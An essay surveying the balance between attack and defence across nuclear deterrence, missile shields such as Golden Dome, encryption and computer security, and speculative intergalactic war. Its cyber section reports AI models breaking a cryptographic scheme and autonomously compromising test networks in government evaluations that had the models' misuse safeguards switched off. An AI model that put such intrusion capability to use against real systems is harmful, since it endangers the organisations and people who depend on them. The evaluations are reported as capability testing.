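Defence was not that strong in any period on these lists, except perhaps the nuclear age, and the evidence from that period is weaker than it looks. Great powers have not fought one another since American and Chinese troops did so in Korea, more than 70 years ago. If such wars still began as often as they did between 1648 and 1789, the odds against so long a gap would be about 30,000 to 1. At the rate of 1815 to 1913, a gap this long would occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time. Fearon notes that wars between great powers had been growing rarer since 1495,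 so some of the decline must have causes other than nuclear weapons.

An average over many periods can also hide a short one in which attackers had the advantage. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* points out that a brief advantage for the attacker is enough to destroy a society for good, whatever happens to the balance afterwards. A defence with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each century has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred centuries, while one with a 99.99 per cent chance each century has a 99 per cent chance of lasting that long. Two or three centuries of data are not enough to distinguish these two defences.

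## Nuclear retaliation and missile shields

No enemy has ever conquered a country that had nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers are safer from conquest than almost any state before them. But they can destroy one another within an hour, so they have to keep watching their rivals.

### Safe from conquest, open to destruction

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that these weapons make war between their owners very unlikely. A leader who starts a conventional war can hope to win it and often survives losing it, but one who tries to conquer a nuclear power may lose his own cities even if his army wins every battle. Waltz thought a fairly small arsenal was enough to deter an attack. A poor state can deter a rich one that has more warheads, as long as the rich one expects some of the poor one's warheads to survive an attack and reach their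 targets.

Retaliation works better against a much richer attacker than most of the defences in the models do, because a richer attacker also has more to lose.

Jervis saw other ways in which nuclear retaliation resembles strong defence. Both sides can be secure at once, at little cost. He estimated that the United States spent less than one per cent of its national income on deterring a direct attack. Neither side has to answer every increase in the other's arsenal, because hiding some missiles costs much less than finding and destroying all of them. Neither side gains by striking first if enough of the victim's weapons would survive.

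But Boulding called this kind of safety "conditional viability", because the state survives only as long as a rival that could destroy it chooses not to. Britain has kept at least one missile submarine at sea at all times since 1969, so that no surprise attack could disarm it. American and Russian satellites watch for launches day and night, because a missile takes only about half an hour to fly from one country to the other. On 26 September 1983 Soviet warning computers reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. Neither country was planning to attack, but the safety of both depended partly on his guess.

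Retaliating after an attack saves nobody and may provoke a second attack. The threat to retaliate still works, as Rothenberg argued in *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems* (1967), because the attacker cannot count on a government in shock to behave sensibly. A government may therefore have good reason to seem a little irrational, which makes it even harder for its rivals to ignore.

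The threat of nuclear retaliation also does not prevent small attacks. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. In 1999 Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. Rothenberg had already thought that nuclear weapons probably deterred major provocations but had no effect on minor ones, or even encouraged them.

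### What happens when both sides build shields

Rothenberg, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked whether the United States and the Soviet Union could replace mutual threats with mutual defence. He considered missiles that shoot down other missiles, shelters for city populations, and better ways to hunt submarines.

The side that builds a shield first gains an immediate advantage, since it has less to fear from retaliation. Rothenberg expected the advantage to be short, because nobody can build city shelters and missile defences quickly or in secret. But a short advantage may itself be dangerous, because the other side may suspect that its rival plans to use the advantage before it disappears, and attack first.

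If the other side has time to respond peacefully, its cheapest response is to add more missiles or fit decoys to those it has. Rothenberg judged that the technology of the 1960s greatly favoured offence over defence. The responding side will probably add more than it needs, because it cannot be sure how well the shield works. It may also build its own shield, which leads the first side to add missiles to overcome it. Both end up about as vulnerable as before, with larger arsenals and less money.

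The Soviet Union put interceptors around Moscow in the 1960s, and the United States fitted several warheads to each of its missiles, partly to overwhelm such defences. Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a system of decoys and hardened warheads meant to get its submarine missiles through to Moscow. In 1972 the two superpowers signed a treaty that limited each to two missile-defence sites, later reduced to one, and so in effect agreed to leave their people exposed. The United States closed its only site in 1976, after a few months of full operation.

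Rothenberg thought mutual defence could work only if an agreement limited offensive weapons while both sides built their shields in parallel. Each addition to a shield would then reduce the damage its owner could expect, and the other side could not offset the improvement by buying more missiles. An attacker would have less to fear from retaliation, but its attack would also achieve less, and greater uncertainty about how either shield would perform should make it more cautious. On balance, he expected nuclear war to become less likely.

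Even then, Rothenberg doubted that the two countries could stop relying on deterrence. A shield over cities leaves farmland exposed, and he saw no affordable way to protect it. An enemy could contaminate the soil with very dirty bombs, and the people the shield had saved would starve. He contrasted this with the Black Death, which killed a large share of Europe's population but left its fields intact, so the survivors could recover.

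### Reagan's programme and Nitze's two tests

In a speech on 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, studied lasers, orbiting interceptors and other ways of destroying Soviet missiles in flight. He admitted in the speech that a country with both a shield and offensive missiles might seem to be preparing to attack.

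A shield against nuclear weapons has to stop a far larger share of attacks than other defences do. If an attacker fires 1,000 warheads and the shield stops 90 per cent of them, 100 arrive. At 99 per cent, 10 arrive, and at 99.9 per cent, one arrives. Ukraine can survive with defences that let through nearly a fifth of the drones Russia launches, but ACDIS (2026), an arms-control programme at the University of Illinois, estimates that a single five-megaton explosion over New York would kill 3.2 million people.

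Several layers of defence can help. If three layers each stop 80 per cent of the warheads that reach them, and the layers fail independently, only 8 in 1,000 warheads get through. But if one kind of decoy works against every layer and each stops only 60 per cent, 64 in 1,000 get through. Decoys can be very cheap, because outside the atmosphere a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead.

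Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, set two tests for any such system in a speech in February 1985. First, the shield must be able to survive an attack on itself. Otherwise an enemy could begin a war by destroying it, and would have a reason to do so quickly. Second, adding to the defence must cost less than adding enough offence to overcome it. If it costs more, the other side will have an incentive to build more missiles, as in Jervis's runaway arms race.

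The second test is harder to pass against a richer rival, which can afford more missiles. Reagan's programme did not produce a system that passed either test. In 1993, after the programme had spent about $30 billion, President Bill Clinton's administration reorganised it to focus on defence against shorter-range missiles.

### The case for relying on defence

Some strategists wanted to move away from retaliation long before Reagan. *Alternatives to Assured Destruction* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972) set out several other strategies for the American government. Donald Brennan popularised the abbreviation MAD, for mutual assured destruction, because he thought the policy was mad. He argued that a government should care more about keeping its own people alive than about being able to kill the other side's.

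The physicist Freeman Dyson took up Brennan's idea in *Weapons and Hope* (1984) and called it "live-and-let-live". He thought it was immoral to base a country's safety on a plan to kill tens of millions of people, and reckless to assume the plan would never go wrong. He wanted the superpowers to move towards non-nuclear weapons that could defend a country without devastating another.

Dyson disliked the elaborate space weapons of Star Wars, though, and wanted deep cuts in offensive missiles, which would leave a shield far fewer warheads to stop. Even an imperfect shield could then make cheating hardly worthwhile. One that stops 90 per cent of warheads lets 100 through when a rival has 1,000, but only 2 when the rival has secretly kept 20 after a disarmament treaty.

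A shield would also have helped Petrov. Rothenberg pointed out that a country with a good defence can wait to see whether a reported attack is real, and can survive a missile fired by accident. He thought that, if neither superpower wanted to attack the other, this might matter more than all the calculations about deterrence.

### Why even good defences may be bad

Charles Glaser, who later helped to define the offence-defence balance, replied to the supporters of missile defence in *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984). He supposed that a shield would work and that both superpowers would have one, whereas most critics said that a shield would not work.

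He first considered shields that let some warheads through. If each side can still get enough through to annihilate the other, both still depend on retaliation, and the shields have added expense but changed little else. If fewer get through, a war would do less damage, but leaders would therefore be less afraid to start one. Whether people are safer depends on which effect is larger.

Even perfect shields would leave two problems, the first of which is conventional war. During the Cold War, American and Soviet armies faced each other in Germany, and each government knew that a battle there might end in the destruction of its own cities. If shields removed that fear, a conventional invasion would become less risky.

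It would also be hard to keep shields perfect. Suppose 100 warheads are enough to ruin a country, and each side has 1,000 that would survive an attack. Without shields, a rival would have to stop more than 900 of them to escape ruin, so a small invention would make no difference. But if both sides had perfect shields, a rival that learned how to get 100 warheads through could ruin the other side without being ruined in return. Each side would therefore fear any sign of progress in the other's laboratories. Glaser expected the arms race to become more intense and agreements to become harder to reach.

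His argument about conventional war depends on geography. Two powers whose armies could not reach each other would lose much less by giving up nuclear threats. The argument about small inventions applies more widely, but it is weaker if defence is so cheap that each side can build far more than it needs. A shield that can stop 10,000 warheads still works when a rival with 1,000 builds another 100, though a new weapon could go around it. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new Russian weapons as answers to American missile defence, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would travel underwater to an enemy's coast.

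### The danger of getting there

Suppose two countries, A and B, each have 1,000 warheads on land, and a surprise attack would destroy 90 per cent of the victim's. If A attacks without a shield, B has 100 left, and all of them reach A. If A builds a shield that stops 90 per cent and waits for B to attack, 100 of B's 1,000 get through. But if A strikes first with the shield, B fires its last 100 warheads and only 10 arrive, so the shield is far more useful to A if it starts the war than if it waits to be attacked.

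B can make this calculation too, so it may attack while the shield is unfinished, or in a crisis it may fire before A can destroy its missiles. B could do either without believing that the shield works well. *Strategic Defenses*, a 1994 paper, warns against even a limited defence that merely appears able to cancel an opponent's deterrent.

Rothenberg noticed that the problem remains if B has the same shield, and that both countries may then be tempted to strike first at the same moment. If the shields cover cities but not missile sites, A can use 500 warheads to destroy 90 per cent of B's missiles, suffer 10 explosions in return, and still land 50 of its remaining 500 warheads on B's cities. B could do the same to A. In *Star Wars* (1986), a published panel discussion, the defence analyst John Pike likewise argued that leaky shields on both sides would favour whoever struck first. The physicist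 George Chapline disputed this and did not think anyone had shown it rigorously.

The result depends on the assumptions. If B keeps 300 of its 1,000 warheads on submarines that A cannot find, 370 survive the surprise attack and 37 get through A's shield. A would also be risking its existence on two complicated operations that nobody had tried in a real war. Rothenberg recommended defending missiles before cities, because protecting missiles makes a surprise attack on them less attractive without weakening the other side's threat to retaliate. His account has the strange consequence that a government reassures its rival by protecting its weapons and alarms it by protecting its people.

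Nitze wanted the two superpowers to manage the change together, first reducing their offensive missiles and then introducing defences in agreed steps, so that neither ever had a large lead. This is close to Rothenberg's condition, and it means that rivals would have to trust each other enough to sign a treaty before they could reach a world that did without trust or treaties.

Reagan proposed to share missile shield technology with the Soviet Union. When he repeated the offer at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share oil equipment or dairy machinery. Sharing the technology would also have made the American shield easier to defeat, because the Soviets would have known exactly how it worked.

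No country has yet started a war because a rival was about to finish a missile shield. But governments have attacked, or considered attacking, rivals that were about to acquire nuclear weapons, which would similarly change who could threaten whom. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They worry that advanced AI could give one state several ways to escape retaliation, including a missile shield that stops everything a rival fires. Rivals who expected this might sabotage the AI project or bomb its data centres to prevent it.

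### How many interceptors it takes

An interceptor can attack a missile while its engines are burning, while its warheads coast through space, or as they come down. The existing American system attacks warheads as they coast, which gives it more time but exposes it to decoys. It is meant to stop only a few North Korean missiles. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) judged that for the next 15 years nobody could rely on it against anything but the simplest attacks. The physicists also found that no system has been shown to be capable of stopping even one warhead in a nuclear attack. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over 70 years, according to ACDIS.

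While its engines are burning, a missile is bright and fragile and has not yet released any decoys. But according to *The "Golden Dome": Space-Based Interceptors and Their Implications*, a 2026 talk, a modern solid-fuel missile's engines burn for only about 170 seconds, and a missile from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle even if its engines stopped after 150. Interceptors on land or at sea usually cannot reach the missile in time, so the defender has to keep interceptors in orbit above the launch site.

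But satellites don't stay above one place. Suppose an interceptor travels 4 kilometres a second and has 100 seconds to reach its target once the defender detects the launch. It can cover a circle 400 kilometres in radius, about a thousandth of the Earth's surface, so the defender needs roughly 1,000 interceptors in orbit to keep one within reach of the launch site. If the attacker shortens the missile's burn by 30 seconds, the radius falls to 280 kilometres and the defender needs about 2,000.

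The physical society's more careful calculations give numbers of the same order. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* reports the society's estimate that stopping four older liquid-fuel missiles fired together from North Korea would take at least 1,600 interceptors, or 400 per missile. That number would protect only part of the United States, and it assumes that the system fires automatically, without checking that the threat is real, and never misses. Protecting the whole continental United States from ten solid-fuel missiles would take about 40,000 interceptors, or 4,000 per missile. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, gives the society's minimum for a single solid-fuel missile as 1,600.

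### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a system to defend the United States against missiles from any enemy, including Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, has an official price of $185 billion over ten years. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system broadly matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over twenty years. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems. The CBO priced its own design because the Golden Dome office did not brief it until late September, as Novelly (2026) reports in *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*.

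The CBO's design includes 7,800 orbiting interceptors, which could engage ten missiles at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. The interceptors account for about 70 per cent of the trillion dollars needed to develop and build the system, or about $70 billion for each of the ten missiles. If an enemy can add an eleventh missile for $200 million, and the defender must enlarge the constellation in proportion, the defender will pay about 350 times as much as the attacker. Mass production might make interceptors much cheaper, and the same satellites could engage other missiles launched later or from elsewhere. But even if the cost fell to a tenth, the defender would still pay about 35 times as much as the attacker, and the system would fail Nitze's second test.

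The CBO also concluded that its design could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. It called the strategic consequences unclear because they would depend on how capable an adversary thought the shield was and how that adversary responded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. A country with such a shield would still have to study its rivals' beliefs and plans.

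The programme has since narrowed its initial aims. On 17 September its head, General Michael Guetlein, said it would prioritise defending against surprise attacks on the country's leaders and attacks by "rogue" states, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by 2028, will mostly connect existing defences. The second, due by 2035, will use newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

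DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the project's first large tests, in the summer, checked software and the links between sensors and weapons. Twelve companies have passed ground tests of parts for the orbiting interceptors, and flight tests are due to start in 2027. Most of the funding so far has come from special budget bills that Republicans can pass without Democratic votes. The Senate Republican leader has indicated that the next such bill, which includes about $18 billion for Golden Dome, is now unlikely to pass.

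Rothenberg's remedy, a limit on offensive weapons, has become harder to arrange. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and China had never joined it.

China is working on orbiting interceptors too. Unnamed sources in *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) said that in late October a Chinese satellite, Shiyan-33, fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth. It is unclear whether the projectile hit. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the tracking company LeoLabs saw slight signs of unusual behaviour by the satellite but could not clearly link them to a weapons test.

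An interceptor that can hit a missile can probably also hit a satellite, and two of the sources said that American officials see the Chinese weapon as a threat to their spacecraft. This bears on Nitze's first test. The CBO's design allows two shots at each of ten missiles, according to the trade publication Army Recognition, so only about 20 of its 7,800 interceptors need to be within reach of a launch site at any moment. An attacker could open a gap by disabling those 20 or so just before launching, rather than destroying the whole constellation, and would need to keep the gap open for less than three minutes.

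## Encryption and computer security

Missile shields cost far more than the missiles that would defeat them, but encryption strongly favours the defender. A phone can scramble a message with a secret key in a tiny fraction of a second, and anyone without the key has to guess it. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its type, can use a key of 128 bits, or binary digits. There are 2¹²⁸ such keys, about 340 billion billion billion billion. An attacker who tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

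This advantage also holds against a much richer attacker. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so ten extra bits offset a thousandfold increase in the attacker's computing power, and twenty offset a millionfold increase. Moving from 128-bit to 256-bit keys in AES multiplies the attacker's work by 2¹²⁸. The defender does only about 40 per cent more work, because AES then scrambles the data in 14 rounds instead of 10.

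If an attacker's computing power doubled every two years, a 128-bit key would take 128 years to become as weak as a 64-bit key is now. The defender could switch to longer keys well before then. But switching would protect only new messages, because an enemy may have stored copies of the old ones.

### What one new idea can do

These figures assume that the attacker can only guess keys. A mathematical shortcut that removed half the bits from a 128-bit key would leave 64 bits to guess. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying every possibility would take about 18 seconds instead of ten trillion years.

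Shortcuts have already weakened RSA, an older system that relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. In September 2026 Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an RSA key of that length is only as strong as a 74-bit key for a cipher like AES, because known factoring methods are much faster than guessing.

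In 2026 a shortcut also weakened HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is genuine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering HAWK as a standard because quantum computers could break most signature schemes now in use, if anyone builds powerful enough ones. HAWK disguises a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions, and its security depends on how hard it is to undo the disguise.

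In May 2025, van Gent and Pulles proved in *HAWK* that an attacker could halve the HAWK scheme's bits of security by knowing a certain kind of hidden symmetry in its grid. No such symmetry was known until Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, found one about a year later. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to develop, although HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped it organise its work.

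Anthropic describes the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The designers offered the smallest version as a challenge and did not intend it for real use. Breaking it should have taken 2⁶⁴ steps but now takes 2³⁸, nearly 70 million times fewer. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, recovered one of these small keys in a few hours on a single server. They estimate that the work for the two larger versions falls from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ steps and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². At a billion billion steps a second, 2¹⁰⁸ would still take about ten million years.

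Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no real system at risk. Doubling the key size would restore the lost strength but remove the efficiency that made the scheme attractive. The designers withdrew HAWK, according to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*. In an earlier NIST competition, researchers completely broke another candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop.

HAWK would probably have failed without AI, only later. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week.

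Claude Mythos Preview made much less progress against AES. It made the best attack on a weakened 7-round version 200 to 800 times faster, but even the faster attack requires the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) argues that ciphers like AES are sturdy because their designers make them messy. Public-key systems, which let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, need a much neater mathematical structure. People have found only a handful of suitable structures and have not studied even the old ones enough to rule out better attacks.

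In the 1940s the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved that no discovery can break a cipher whose key is random, as long as the message, and never reused. But the two sides have to deliver and guard a key as long as all the messages they will ever send. The Soviet Union used this system during the Second World War, but its printers duplicated some of the key pages, which eventually let American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 Soviet messages.

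### Ways around the cipher

A message has to be readable at both ends, so an attacker can bypass the cipher by breaking into one of the computers that use it. Attackers usually get in by exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, or tricking or bribing people. Encryption software can have flaws too. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview found several in major encryption libraries, the shared code that other programs use to encrypt data. The mathematics was sound, but programmers had made mistakes in implementing it.

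In May 2021 criminals used a stolen password to enter the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The account was old and needed only a password. The intruders encrypted the company's files and demanded money for the key. The company shut the pipeline for five days and paid about $4.4 million. Strong encryption, a defensive technology, helped the attackers keep control of what they had seized, as machine guns had helped Germany to hold Belgium.

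Suppose that in a given year an attacker has one chance in a billion of breaking a company's cipher, a 10 per cent chance of finding an unrepaired flaw in its software, and a 20 per cent chance of getting a working password. If these chances are independent, the attacker has a 28 per cent chance of getting in that year, and making the cipher a billion times stronger would barely change that.

An overwhelming defensive advantage in one component does not give the whole system the same advantage. A power that wants to ignore its neighbours needs a strong defence on every route they could use, and one very strong barrier is poor evidence that the other routes are well defended.

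Encryption still limits what attackers can do. A spy who taps a cable can no longer read everything that passes along it, and has to break into targets one at a time. But distance does not make these break-ins harder. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists "immediate intercontinental proximity" among the features of conflict between computer networks. In Boulding's terms, the loss-of-strength gradient is close to zero.

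### AI as the attacker

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks on their own. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Its December report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), describes a much harder test, on a network with stronger security controls whose builders had not deliberately left a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised this network in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

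GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute.

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup error gave them a head start. No security team was watching the network either. A team might have noticed the intruder and shut it out.

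Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in February that attackers, including groups linked to states, were already using AI against real targets. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the institute published its results in December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

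Many organisations do not take basic security precautions. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites British government figures showing that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

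### Can defenders find the flaws first?

In principle, defenders with equally good AI should eventually get ahead. A software company can search its program for flaws before releasing it, while outsiders usually have to wait. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, heavy searching by both sides also favours the defender if the program stops changing. Google's AI, for example, found a flaw in the database program SQLite that human reviewers had missed, and the flaw was repaired before the affected version came out. Murphy and Stone, who give this example, think teams of AI agents may soon check all the software that companies like Google rely on.

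Some researchers hope to go further with formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program meets its specification. Beren Millidge, who has written about war between galaxies, assumes that cyber defence wins in the long run. But formal verification does not stop an employee from giving away a password.

Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find. Anthropic says AI models already discover so many that people struggle to check and fix them all. Checking can take much longer than discovery, as it did when Claude Mythos Preview found an improved attack on weakened AES in a week and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it worked.

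A software patch protects only the computers that install it. It also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. Organisations may still have good reasons to delay installing it. A hospital, for example, cannot easily restart machines that are treating patients, and an update may stop old software from working. Lohn lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, including defenders' need for reliability and their greater bureaucracy, and nine arguments that defenders have it. He concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will help attackers or defenders.

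Defenders could gain time if AI companies gave them the strongest models first. This head start may be short, because other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the original safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models had 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute cautions that open-weight models may not match the larger jumps that closed models have made since February 2026. Even a four-month lead could be useful to a business that installs updates within two weeks, but not to one that takes a year.

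Slow businesses have often escaped attack because they were not worth the trouble. Murphy and Stone argue that skilled attackers were too scarce to go after every vulnerable company. Suppose a break-in costs $20,000 in skilled labour and succeeds one time in ten. It pays only if the attacker expects to gain more than $200,000 from a success. If AI cuts the cost to $200, that threshold falls to $2,000. Murphy and Stone expect many more attacks on such companies, which tend to spend heavily on defence only after being attacked.

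Even a careful organisation depends on its suppliers' security. In 2020 intruders whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to network-management software made by SolarWinds. As many as 18,000 customers, including several American government departments, installed the update, so the usual precaution of updating software promptly gave the intruders a way in.

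## Calculations of war between galaxies

Distance, which gives no protection on a computer network, ought to give the most protection between galaxies. The AI researcher Beren Millidge tried to calculate how much in an essay of November 2025, which Wiblin retold on his podcast the following June. Millidge imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. Each galaxy holds one civilisation that can use the energy of all the galaxy's stars. The two civilisations are equally strong, have nothing left to invent, and cannot travel or send messages faster than light. He leaves out diplomacy, hacking and propaganda.

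Millidge concludes that the attacker would have to use far more resources than a well-prepared defender, and more than the conquered galaxy would be worth. The war would last millions of years, perhaps billions. He warns that he is not a physicist and may have particular points wrong. Both he and some of his critics do make mistakes, but simple arithmetic is enough to check which conclusions still hold.

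### Beams that give no warning

The first weapon Millidge considers is a laser powered by starlight. He assumes that the attacker has surrounded its stars with Dyson spheres, which are swarms of solar collectors that catch most of a star's light. He also assumes that it can aim lasers from all over its galaxy at one place in the defender's. Together the lasers deliver 10³⁵ watts, roughly a hundredth of the light output of all the stars in the Milky Way. The defender gets no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the beam.

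Millidge estimates that this beam would vaporise the Earth in 10 microseconds, and Wiblin says a few microseconds. Both times are too short, though the error makes no practical difference. Tearing the Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10³² joules, which the beam would deliver in two milliseconds.

In Boulding's terms, a beam loses little strength on the way, but the attacker has to aim it with very old information. The targeting lag is the time from when light leaves the target to when a weapon aimed using that light can reach it. Light from a target at distance d takes d/c to reach the attacker, where c is the speed of light, and the beam takes another d/c to reach the target. The lag is therefore 2d/c, or 5 million years between these two galaxies.

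Astronomers can predict the paths of stars over that time, but a habitat with an engine can leave its predicted path. If it changes its speed by 1 metre a second just after the attacker's last view of it, then, ignoring gravity, it will be 1.6 × 10¹⁴ metres from its expected place when the beam arrives. That is about 1,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

Small changes of course protect only habitats that already drift between the stars, because gravity keeps the others in orbit around a star. A change of 1 metre a second only shifts an orbiting habitat to a slightly different orbit. After 5 million years an attacker would not know which side of the star the habitat was on, but could still burn everything near the star. To escape from the Sun, a habitat at the Earth's distance would have to speed up by about 12 kilometres a second.

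### How wide the laser has to be

A laser beam spreads as it travels, and a narrow laser's beam spreads more than a wide one's. At distance L, a laser of width D and wavelength λ makes a spot about 2λL/D wide. Millidge wants a spot a few hundred kilometres wide and thinks lasers thousands of kilometres across could produce it. By this formula, a green laser would have to be about 8 × 10¹⁰ metres wide to make a 300-kilometre spot, which is more than half the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A laser 5,000 kilometres wide would make a spot nearly 5 million kilometres across.

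*Search for Astrophysical Nanosecond Optical Transients with TAIGA-HiSCORE Array* (2021) calculates that a laser one kilometre wide makes a spot 50 million kilometres in radius at 10,000 light years, and scaling that up to Andromeda's distance gives the same answer. Millidge's own figure for telescopes also supports it. He says that seeing one-kilometre details in Andromeda takes telescopes spread over 100 times the Earth-Sun distance. Lasers obey the same optics, so making a spot 300 kilometres wide takes an instrument 300 times smaller, which is still a third of the Earth-Sun distance across.

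An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, rightly calls this Millidge's biggest mistake but overcorrects. It says the laser would have to be between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ metres wide, which is at least 1,000 times too wide for visible light, though about right for microwaves. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) rules out beams altogether, because even a laser array as wide as a planet would spread its light over a spot 20 times as wide as the Earth-Sun distance. But its own formula gives a spot 2.9 million kilometres wide, a fiftieth of the Earth-Sun distance. That is 1,000 times narrower than the article says, so the light in the spot is a million times stronger.

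Nobody knows whether a laser about a third as wide as the Earth's orbit is possible. Lubin (2016), in *The Search for Directed Intelligence*, ranks civilisations by the arrays of small lasers they could build. A class 4 civilisation could build one 10 kilometres wide, and he thinks humanity could get there this century. A class 11 civilisation could build one 10¹¹ metres wide and run it on the power of a star. A Dyson sphere the size of the Earth's orbit would have room for it. But the waves from all the lasers would have to stay in step to within a fraction of a wavelength, even though light takes more than five minutes to cross the array.

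An attacker that only wants to kill a planet can use a wider spot. According to *The Local Galactic Transient Survey Applied to an Optical Search* (Thomas, LeBaron and colleagues, 2025), an array 10 kilometres wide in Andromeda would make a spot here about ten times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. If lasers of roughly that size spread 10³⁵ watts over such a spot, the light would be about 40 million times as strong as sunlight on the Earth and would boil away the oceans in less than ten minutes.

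The wider spot also makes aiming possible, though still difficult. To hit a 300-kilometre spot after 5 million years, the attacker would have to know its target's velocity to within two billionths of a metre a second. It would need to know the Sun's velocity only to within about a centimetre a second to hit somewhere in the inner solar system. It would also have to predict how passing stars would pull the Sun off course and how gravity would bend the beam.

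The critique makes two more objections to the beam. The first is that lasers across a galaxy could not signal to one another fast enough to act as one instrument during a battle. They would not need to, because each star's lasers could aim separately at a predictable target and fire at a time agreed 100,000 years earlier. The second is that dust and gas between the galaxies would absorb the beam. Thomas and colleagues find that losses between the galaxies are negligible and that dust inside the two galaxies would absorb up to about half the light. Millidge's figure of 0.1 per cent is therefore too low, but an attacker could tolerate losing half.

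Millidge's warning about fixed targets still holds after all these corrections. Anyone who could gather this much power would be a danger to a planet or a Dyson sphere in another galaxy.

### Scattering as a defence

Millidge's answer is for the defender to stop living around stars. It would take its stars apart, store the hydrogen as fuel for fusion reactors, and spread its population over billions of habitats that change course at random. He compares attacking these habitats to "trying to punch holes in a fog".

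An attacker that cannot pinpoint a habitat could burn the whole area where it might be. Suppose that destroying a habitat means burning through a metre of steel, which takes about 60 billion joules per square metre. A habitat that has changed its speed by 1 metre a second could be anywhere in a disc 1.6 × 10¹⁴ metres in radius, as seen from the attacker's galaxy. The full beam could burn that whole disc in 13 hours and a billion such discs in 1.5 million years, so a change of 1 metre a second is not enough to protect habitats from a patient attacker.

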